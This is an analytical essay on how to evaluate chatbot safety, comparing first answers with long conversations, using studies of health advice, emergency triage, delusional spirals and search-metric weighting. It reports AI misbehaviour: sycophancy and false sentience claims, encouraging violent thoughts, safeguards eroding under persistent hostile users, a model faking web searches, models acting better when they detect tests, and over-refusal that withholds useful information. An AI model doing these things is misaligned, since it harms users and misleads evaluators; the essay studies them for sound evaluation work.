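The best evidence on everyday use comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who found 15,555 health conversations among the 202,590 that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. A language model rated the safety of each answer on Kempermann and colleagues' scale from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or lower. The high-risk share ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan, although the median score was 6 in every country.

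The risk depended heavily on the type of question. Between 40% and 48% of conversations about particular conditions and their care were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those in which users wanted general health information.

One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. A conversation could have several faults. In 50 of them, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional. In 18, it gave dosages for prescription-strength drugs without safeguards, in one case to a pregnant user. In nine, it gave potentially harmful advice without a warning. The ibuprofen answer is therefore a realistic failure, though missing referrals were much more common than missing warnings.

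These ratings measure risk, and nobody knows how many users followed the advice or came to harm. The researcher found a specific fault in every flagged conversation, but reviewing those conversations couldn't reveal dangerous answers the judge had passed.

The main problem in comparing short and long conversations is the scoring. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't report results by length, and scoring each conversation by its worst answer gives long ones more chances to fail. Suppose every answer had an independent 4% chance of a high-risk rating. Then 4% of one-answer conversations would be high-risk, compared with 22% of those with six answers and 56% of those with twenty. The one-in-five figure could mean that a fifth of first answers are high-risk, or that far fewer are and the risk builds up over the conversation. Publishing the position of each conversation's first high-risk answer would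 show which.

The same problem affects the study's most surprising result, that newer models did worse. In India, the high-risk share rose from 10.9% with GPT-3.5 to 28.9% with GPT-5.1, and also rose in the other three countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less often or keep people talking longer. Longer conversations would raise the high-risk share even if no individual answer had become more dangerous.

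Some single answers are dangerous because of something the user said long before. The researchers rated 5,657 of the conversations again after giving the judge a profile of each user drawn from earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. In one case, the rating for advice to do heavy exercises fell from 6 to 1 because the user had a history of surgery on the small intestine. If the woman with the sore back had mentioned warfarin in an old conversation, a chatbot with access to it could have warned her in its first answer.

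### Emergencies and search summaries

Tests of triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, show that a single answer can also contribute to a death. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health tool that OpenAI launched that January. They wrote 60 medical cases with 16 versions of each and collected 960 responses, or one per version.

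The tool recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from an American association of family doctors, reports that the tool also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases.

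According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary for clinicians, playing down the symptoms in a case shifted the advice toward less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That would raise a 10% chance of such a shift to about 57%. Many patients play down their symptoms, and someone who is told to wait may be too ill to ask again by the next day.

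The 52% figure doesn't necessarily apply to everyone who describes an emergency to a chatbot, because doctors wrote the cases. A real patient might describe the same illness more vaguely or add details after the first answer. But the test does show that short exchanges can carry serious risks.

Search summaries are often single exchanges too. Hu and colleagues found safeguards missing from summaries about baby care and pregnancy. This is evidence of how likely a bad answer is, but not of how much harm follows.

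### What happens in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but eventually give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages. A test of only the first answer would miss that failure.

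The most detailed records of long conversations come from people who were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 users, an average of about 20,600 each. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About one in three disclosures of violent thoughts drew encouragement from the chatbot. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

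Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers accept that long conversations may weaken a chatbot's safeguards, or that people may keep talking to a chatbot because it says it loves them. Their sample can't show how often long conversations go wrong, because they looked for people who had already been harmed.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effect of length more directly. It gave other models 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users and had each model write the next reply. The rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose to 41.1% when the models also saw about 350 earlier messages, or roughly 175 turns, but it was already 30.0% without them.

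Newer models did better on some measures. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations. Much of that drop is because the researchers deliberately picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet scored only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is the fairer comparison, and it is still a large improvement.

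Undesirable behaviour can also start much earlier than the hundredth message. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of such behaviour in chatbots, mainly scores replies to opening messages. It also includes 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which the first answer followed the test's rules and a later one broke them. A test that scored only the first answer would have passed the chatbot in all 229. The conversations were chosen for this pattern, so the number doesn't show how common it is.

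### How common is serious harm in ordinary use?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) contained evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

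Most of the patterns of reality distortion escalated over the conversation. A user would describe a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build on the confirmation. Users often asked questions such as "am I crazy?", which looks like probing, but they treated each reassuring answer as further proof, so these follow-up questions made the distortion worse. The other patterns, such as asking Claude to judge a partner or write every message to him, mostly stayed at about the same level.

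Sharma and colleagues point out that the 0.048% is probably too low, because they could count a case only if the user revealed the harm in the same conversation. The method is therefore much better at finding harm in long conversations than after single answers. If the woman with the sore back takes the ibuprofen and never writes again, her conversation can't count as a case of actual harm, even if she is harmed.

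OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to detect and that the estimates may change considerably.

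Neither figure counts people harmed by ChatGPT or shows how long their conversations were. A person in crisis may send one message and leave, so the first answer may be the only chance to help.

OpenAI also reports that its safeguards have improved. It estimated in the same post that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The later post gives no starting rates. If safe responses rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, the improvement is 50% either way, but the first case leaves four times as many unsafe responses.

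### The case for scoring the whole conversation

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026) argues that mental health tests of chatbots should score the whole course of a conversation. Most current tests grade a single reply, often the last, so they can't show when a chatbot first endorsed a false belief or how the problem grew. The paper, written mostly by psychiatrists and other mental health clinicians and researchers, recommends that evaluators report results turn by turn and check short tests against much longer conversations.

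They also argue that text alone isn't enough to judge harm. Two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and someone can lose sleep or withdraw from friends without the chatbot writing anything obviously unsafe. Researchers would therefore have to ask people how certain they feel after a conversation and track what they do later. Text is also insufficient for short exchanges, since the ibuprofen conversation doesn't record whether the woman took the tablets.

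A chatbot can also fail by withdrawing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one more risk factor for suicide in each message. The model they tested, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further discussion as the conversation went on. Because every message added a risk factor, the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more serious situation.

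Changes can even build up across separate conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the weekly conversations that 110 people had with GPT-4.1 over four weeks. The model gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it also became more likely to set limits or suggest outside help instead of disagreeing. More referrals may well be good for these users, so this isn't clear evidence of declining safety, but a test of a single conversation would not have detected the change.

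Morrin and colleagues still consider tests of single replies essential for acute dangers. A dangerous dose or a missed emergency is an acute danger, so their argument does little to weaken the case for testing first answers.

### People who keep pushing

Someone who wants help with something harmful has an obvious reason to write back after a refusal. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), every model that initially refused harmful requests became substantially more likely to comply when a hostile user persisted. A safe first answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist deliberate misuse.

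People can also push a chatbot toward advice that endangers only themselves. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a user says they intend to treat their own illness. At least one answer was unsafe in 71.6% of them. Of the 2,915 conversations with a fully safe first answer, 1,789 (61.4%) later became unsafe. These were 62% of all conversations with an unsafe answer, so testing only first answers would have missed most of the failures.

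But the test always continues for three turns, and real users may stop sooner. At most 27% of first answers were unsafe, while 45% of conversations began safely and became unsafe later. If only 41% of users sent a second message, as in WildChat, the later failures would affect at most 18% of users. People determined to treat themselves probably continue more often, but their rate is unknown. Researchers would have to measure it on refused medical requests, since people who get what they want have less reason to continue.

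### Comparing the expected harm

Expected harm is the number of exposures multiplied by the chance that each causes harm and by the severity of that harm. Only the number of exposures is even roughly known.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that about 40 million US adults use ChatGPT Health each day. That seems implausible for a tool then less than two months old, so the figure more likely covers everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

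| | Single answers about health | Long conversations in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Perhaps 40 million people a day, including some in longer conversations | Some part of the 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Chance of a bad answer | Unknown for first answers; about one in five conversations has a high-risk answer | 30% to 41% failed to discourage self-harm in excerpts from harmed users; unknown in general |
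| Chance that a bad answer causes harm | Unknown | Unknown |
| Severity | From trivial to fatal | From distress to death |

Invented numbers show how much depends on the unknown rows. Suppose 40 million people a day each get one answer about health, 4% of the answers are dangerous, and one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to serious injury. That makes 1,120 serious injuries a week. Now suppose all 1.2 million people in crisis have long conversations, 5% of them get a dangerous answer, and one in 100 of those is seriously harmed as a result. That makes 600 a week. If the last rate were one in 50, the total would be 1,200, and long conversations would do more harm.

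No study can distinguish a rate of one in 50 from one in 100, or one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, so any confident claim that most harm comes from one kind of conversation relies on guesses about these rates. Better estimates would require linking conversations to medical records, with users' consent, and including people who asked one question and left. Morrin and colleagues propose such links for mental health. A system that waits for doctors to report suspected cases would probably miss many ordinary medication errors, because a doctor treating a bleeding stomach may never ask where the patient got the dosing advice.

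In the long conversations that worry clinicians, the chatbot typically starts well and gets worse, or agrees with the user throughout. That is a good reason to test long conversations as well as first answers, but not to give a chatbot credit for recovering from a bad first answer.

### When one instruction starts hours of work

The distinction between short and long conversations doesn't hold for AI agents, which can do a lot of work between user messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

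The 27 hours is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner. By definition, the model fails about half of the tasks of that length. So a user can now hand over several days' work in one message, which a conversation log would show as a single turn, and there is a substantial chance that the result will be wrong.

Users can stop an agent partway through, but they seldom do. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users objected to the agent's work about ten times as often as they interrupted it, so most objections came after the agent had finished. Many turns in those sessions were presumably short. During a task that takes hours, people might interrupt more often, or they might do something else and not watch the agent.

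Objecting afterwards works fairly well for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It works much less well if the agent has sent an email, paid a bill or deleted the only copy of a file. The person may ask the right question and get an honest, accurate answer about what went wrong, but the answer doesn't undo the action.

Suppose the woman with the sore back asks an agent to order something for the pain. An agent with access to her pharmacy account could find the warfarin prescription and choose paracetamol, which would make it safer than a chatbot that knows only what she types. An agent that doesn't check the account could order ibuprofen before she has read anything about it. She might still notice the mistake when the parcel arrives, but a payment or file deletion takes effect immediately. A test that questions the agent after it reports back can show whether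 it admits the mistake and cancels the order, but this helps only if the order can still be cancelled.

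## How should an evaluation weight the first answer?

Measures of search quality usually weight each result by the chance that a user will look at it. A good result in tenth place doesn't help someone who reads only the first, so any measure has to assume something about how far people read. Evaluators could weight the answers in a conversation in the same way.

### Weights for one list of results

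Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, proposed one of the simplest measures of this kind. It assumes that everyone looks at the first result, and that after each result the user goes on to the next with a fixed probability. From here on, *q* stands for that probability. If *r*₁ is the relevance of the first result, *r*₂ that of the second and so on, the score is

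RBP = (1 − *q*)(*r*₁ + *r*₂*q* + *r*₃*q*² + …).

The factor 1 − *q* makes the weights add up to 1. The first result accounts for half of the score for an impatient user (*q* = 0.5), but only 5% for a patient user (*q* = 0.95).

Park and Moffat (2008), in *Parameter Sensitivity in Rank-Biased Precision*, count the need to choose *q* as a drawback of the measure. The choice can change which system ranks first. Balog and Zhai describe a study by Carterette and colleagues that compared search systems from a research competition, using simulated users with different amounts of patience. In searches for information on a topic, the systems that served impatient users best ranked no higher than third on any of the competition's traditional measures.

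### Weights for a series of queries

These weights cover a single query, but people often reword a query and try again. Järvelin, Price and colleagues (2008) extended an older measure, discounted cumulative gain, to whole search sessions. Result *n* of query *m* gets the weight

1 / [(1 + log_u *m*) × log_v(*n* + 1)],

where smaller values of the bases *u* and *v* represent less patient users. With *u* = 4, the results of the second query count for 67% as much as those of the first, and the results of the third for 56%.

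Lipani, Carterette and Yilmaz, in *From a User Model for Query Sessions to Session Rank Biased Precision*, derived their weights from an explicit model of what users do. After looking at a result, a user can read the next one, reword the query or leave. The chance of leaving is 1 − *q*. A second number, *b*, divides the rest, so the user reads on with probability *bq* and rewords the query with probability (1 − *b*)*q*. Adding up the chances of rewording after the first result, the second and so on gives the chance that someone who has sent one query will send another:

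(1 − *b*)*q* / (1 − *bq*).

If *q* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, that chance is 43%. The weight of result *n* of query *m* is then

(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *b*)*q* / (1 − *bq*)]^(*m* − 1) × (*bq*)^(*n* − 1).

Lipani and colleagues compared both session measures with 1,257 recorded search sessions and found that the logarithmic discount described users poorly. They also criticise the simpler rules of scoring only the last query or combining the scores of all queries regardless of session length. Both rules favour long sessions, because a search engine has more information by the end. Chatbot tests that score only the last answer have the same problem.

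A chatbot usually gives one answer to each message, so the user has no list to read down and *b* is 0. The weight for turn *k* becomes (1 − *q*)*q*^(*k* − 1), which is the weighting used in rank-biased precision, with turns in place of results.

### Trying the weights on real conversations

With WildChat's continuation rate (*q*) of 41%, the first three turns get weights of 59%, 24% and 10%. If the first answer is harmful and all later ones are safe, the conversation scores 41% for safety.

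A constant rate fits real conversations badly, though. It predicts far fewer long conversations than Zhao and colleagues found in WildChat.

The prediction already fails at the second turn. In a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations from Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), about 67% had at most two user messages. Since 59% of WildChat conversations have only one turn, about 8% must have exactly two.

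| Conversation ends after | Constant rate of 41% | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 59% | 59% |
| 2 turns | 24% | About 8% |
| 3 to 10 turns | 17% | About 29% |
| More than 10 turns | 0.013% | 3.7% |

About four in five users who reached a second turn went on to a third, so the continuation rate roughly doubles once someone has replied. The logarithmic discount errs in the other direction. If *u* is set so that 41% of users reach a second turn, the discount implies that about 17% reach an eleventh.

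The simplest fix is to measure the continuation rate at each turn instead of assuming it is constant. Let *c*₁ be the share of conversations that continue after the first turn, *c*₂ the share of those conversations that also continue after the second, and so on. The chance of reaching turn 3 is *c*₁*c*₂. Evaluators should also measure these rates separately for each kind of task.

### What should the weights measure?

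Balog and Zhai describe a framework for search measures that separates the share of a user's attention each result gets from the chance that it is the last one viewed. With a constant continuation rate, the two are equal, so an evaluation doesn't have to choose between them. They differ in WildChat, where the first answer is the last one in 59% of conversations, but because conversations average 2.52 turns, first answers make up only about 40% of all answers.

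Weighting by the share of answers makes a talkative chatbot look safer, because extra safe turns dilute a bad first answer. Evaluators can avoid this by counting harmful answers per conversation:

*h*₁ + *c*₁*h*₂ + *c*₁*c*₂*h*₃ + …,

where *h*₁ is the chance that the first answer is harmful, *h*₂ the chance for the second, and so on. The first answer gets full weight because everyone reads it.

This count ignores repairs, so it suits dangers that begin as soon as someone reads the answer, as when a woman takes the ibuprofen before writing back. If people act only after the conversation ends, a repair protects them, so the earlier formula *h*(1 − *pr*) is better.

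The continuation rate also depends on the answer. Balog and Zhai point out that users may stop sooner once they have found a highly relevant result. A measure called expected reciprocal rank therefore assumes that users stop as soon as they find a result that is good enough. But a chatbot user can be satisfied with a dangerous answer, so a safety test needs to judge separately how complete each answer looks to the user, which affects whether she continues, and how safe it is, which determines the score. The ibuprofen answer looks complete but omits the warning, so it should get a low continuation rate and a failing grade.

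The *Manifesto from Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 24352* (2025), a framework for evaluating conversational agents, makes a related distinction between system-centred criteria, which need people only to label the system's output, and user-centred criteria, which concern people's experience and the consequences of use. An expert can judge from the text alone whether an answer mentions warfarin, but finding out how many users would have asked about it requires data about users.

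An evaluation also can't use the continuation rate in place of the probing rate. Giving later answers a weight of 41% assumes that every user who continues sends a message that would prompt a repair, but judging by the chat logs, users check or challenge only 7% to 10% of first answers. One solution is to use the same proportions in the test. Out of 500 test conversations modelled on WildChat, 295 would stop after the first answer and 205 would continue, but only 35 to 50 of the second messages would question the answer. The rest would ask for a shorter version, add a detail or change the subject.

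### Four policies and two models

Evaluators can weight each answer by how often users see it, so that later corrections don't hide bad first answers. They could also report results for first answers separately from results after follow-up questions, set a minimum standard for first answers where mistakes can cause severe harm, or draw test questions from real use.

Suppose a company has to choose between two models, Early and Late. Early usually gives a safe first answer. Late often leaves something important out of its first answer about medicines, but nearly always supplies it if the user asks a follow-up question. Questions about medicines make up 2% of what the company's users ask, and mistakes on other subjects are less serious.

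| Share of harmful answers | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, first answer | 1% | 10% |
| Medicines, after probing | 1% | 0.5% |
| Everything else, first answer | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The choice of policy changes which model looks safer.

| Policy | Early | Late | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight medicine answers by use, with 10% of users probing | 1% | 9.05% | Early |
| Report both medicine scores | 1% and 1% | 10% and 0.5% | Early at first, Late after probing |
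| Allow at most 2% harmful first answers about medicines | Pass | Fail | Early |
| Score first answers to a random sample of real questions | 0.61% | 0.49% | Late |

Weighting by use gives the most direct estimate of harm, but it needs a value for *p*, which nobody has measured well. That hardly matters for these two models, because Late would rank higher only if more than about 95% of users probed. If two models' first answers were closer in safety, a small error in *p* could reverse their ranking.

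Separate scores need no estimate of *p*, so evaluators could start reporting them now. They also let different buyers reach different conclusions. A hospital whose pharmacists question every answer might reasonably choose Late, while a company that runs a chatbot for the public should choose Early. But two numbers don't produce a ranking, and a company can advertise whichever is better.

A minimum standard prevents good results elsewhere from making up for dangerous first answers. But where to set the limit is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Both models would fail with a limit of 0.5% and pass with a limit of 15%. A standard also can't show which of two passing models is safer, so an evaluation needs a score as well.

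Late scores better under random sampling because every harmful answer counts equally and questions about medicines are rare. In 10,000 sampled questions, Late would give roughly 20 harmful answers about medicines and 29 others, while Early would give roughly two about medicines and 59 others. If a harmful answer about medicines counted more than about 1.6 times as much as any other, Early would score better.

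### Drawing the questions from real use

Software engineers have used this kind of sampling for decades. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (StickyMinds), John Musa, a founder of software reliability engineering, explains how to test software using an operational profile, a list of the tasks a system performs and the probability of each. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Academies, 1999) describes such models of use as a way to apply statistical principles to software testing.

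Musa's example is a telephone service that forwards calls and faxes. Processing fax calls made up 17% of the service's use, so that operation received 85 of the 500 test cases. He adjusts the frequencies for critical operations, the correction that the sample for Early and Late needed. He also reports that customer-reported problems fell tenfold after AT&T adopted the whole approach for a telephone switching system, though other changes between the two releases may have contributed.

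The same method applied to WildChat would assign about 310 of 500 test prompts to creative and other writing and about 32 to factual questions. At most a handful of those factual questions would be about medicines.

OpenAI has tried something similar on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series. They cut conversations off after a randomly chosen user message, had the new model write the next answer, and used another model to check that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on real answers to test the predictions.

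The method was good at predicting the direction of changes in behaviour. For types of prohibited content whose rates changed by at least half between releases, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in seven. The method was less good at estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst estimate was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The method predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

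Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. When asked to spot tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and at least 98.9% of those in each traditional test.

How evaluators sample conversations determines how much first answers count. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages, so a six-turn conversation was six times as likely to contribute as a one-turn conversation. In traffic like WildChat's, about 40% of the sampled answers would be first answers. In a separate test on WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last answer in each conversation, so about 59% of those answers were first answers. Neither test continues after the new answer, so the new model can't repair its own mistake. When the new answer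 comes later in a conversation, though, the new model can pass by correcting a mistake the old model made.

Realistic questions don't help if nobody checks for the right fault. None of the categories Sheahan and Carroll list covers a missing medical warning. The ibuprofen question could easily appear in a sample of realistic questions, but the answer would pass unless OpenAI's separate search for new kinds of failure happened to find the omission.

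### Private data and changing habits

Outside evaluators can't copy OpenAI's method exactly, because companies keep their users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat also predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, which is useful for conversations two or three years old but not accurate enough to separate two similar models.

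Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, as for other faults. Companies could help without releasing conversations by publishing continuation and probing rates for each type of question, along with each type's share of traffic.

Even a company with perfect records has to allow for change. Wohlin notes in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that a reliability estimate based on use becomes a problem when new services or habits change that use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next, though changes to the chatbot's instructions may partly explain this.

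Evaluators can account for some of these changes by keeping separate results for each type of question and updating the weights. If medicine questions rose from 2% to 5% of traffic, Early's overall rate of harmful first answers would rise from 0.61% to 0.62%, while Late's would rise from 0.49% to 0.79%. Evaluators could see that the ranking had reversed without running the test again. Updating the weights doesn't help when people start asking questions that the test never included.

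### Rare and severe harm

Random samples contain too few of the most dangerous questions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 first answers about medicines are harmful, evaluators need to check about 3,000 such answers and find none harmful (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If medicines make up 2% of questions, that would take a random sample of about 150,000 questions.

An evaluation needs far fewer questions if it tests 3,000 about medicine and 3,000 others, then gives the medicine results a weight of 2% when estimating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of oversampling, with a correction afterwards, as a future improvement to their method. The evaluation can then use the same 6,000 answers to check a minimum standard and to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

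Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million would probably miss it, yet it would happen about four times a day on a service with 40 million daily conversations. Evaluators have to look for failures this rare with prompts designed to provoke them, and report the results separately because those prompts don't represent normal use. Gradual harm in long conversations also needs its own tests, since first answers can't reveal it.

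### Warnings, refusals and clarifying questions

A strict standard for first answers could make chatbots worse in other ways, because the easiest way to meet it is to include every warning and refuse to give any dose. CarryOnBench showed that models already withhold useful information from people with harmless purposes, and a test that checks only for harm would reward them for it.

Evaluators can discourage this by checking whether the first answer is useful and reasonably short as well as safe.

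| First answer to the ibuprofen question | Harm check only | Harm, usefulness and length |
|---|---|---|
| The dose alone | Fail | Fail |
| The dose and a short warning about blood thinners | Pass | Pass |
| The dose and a list of every known interaction | Pass | Fail |
| "Ask your doctor," with no dose | Pass | Fail |
| "Do you take any other medicines?" | Pass | Wait for the next answer |

Someone still has to decide which warnings are essential. If the rubric requires 20 of them, even a good answer will be long. A pharmacist could limit the list to interactions that are serious and common enough to matter, then check that ordinary readers notice the warnings.

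The clarifying question in the last row is harder to score. It contains no advice, so it can't give the woman a dangerous dose, but a test that expects a complete first answer would mark it as unhelpful and so push models towards guessing. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* argues that training already encourages guessing, because the people who rate single replies can't see how a question might improve the next answer.

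One remedy is to judge a clarifying question by the conversations it leads to. CollabLLM, a training method the post describes, has a simulated user continue the conversation in several ways after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the average score of those conversations, so a good question can get a higher reward than a hasty answer. In a trial with 201 people writing documents, those using the trained model rated their documents higher and worked more efficiently than those using the original. Telling the original model to ask clarifying questions didn't work as well, because users found that version repetitive and inefficient.

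A simpler rule would be to score the first advice the model gives, even if the model asks a question first. Laban and colleagues already sort each reply into one of seven types, including clarification, refusal and answer attempt, and score only the answer attempts. But their simulated conversations continue until an attempt is correct or the user has nothing more to reveal, so a model can still succeed after a wrong answer. A safety test would stop at the first attempt, right or wrong.

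The simulated user should answer only what the model asks. For example, she should mention warfarin if the model asks about other medicines, but not if it asks how long her back has hurt. Some simulated users should also leave without replying, as some real ones will. A woman who leaves after the model's question has had no help from the chatbot, but it also hasn't given her a dose to act on, and the leaflet in the medicine packet warns about warfarin.
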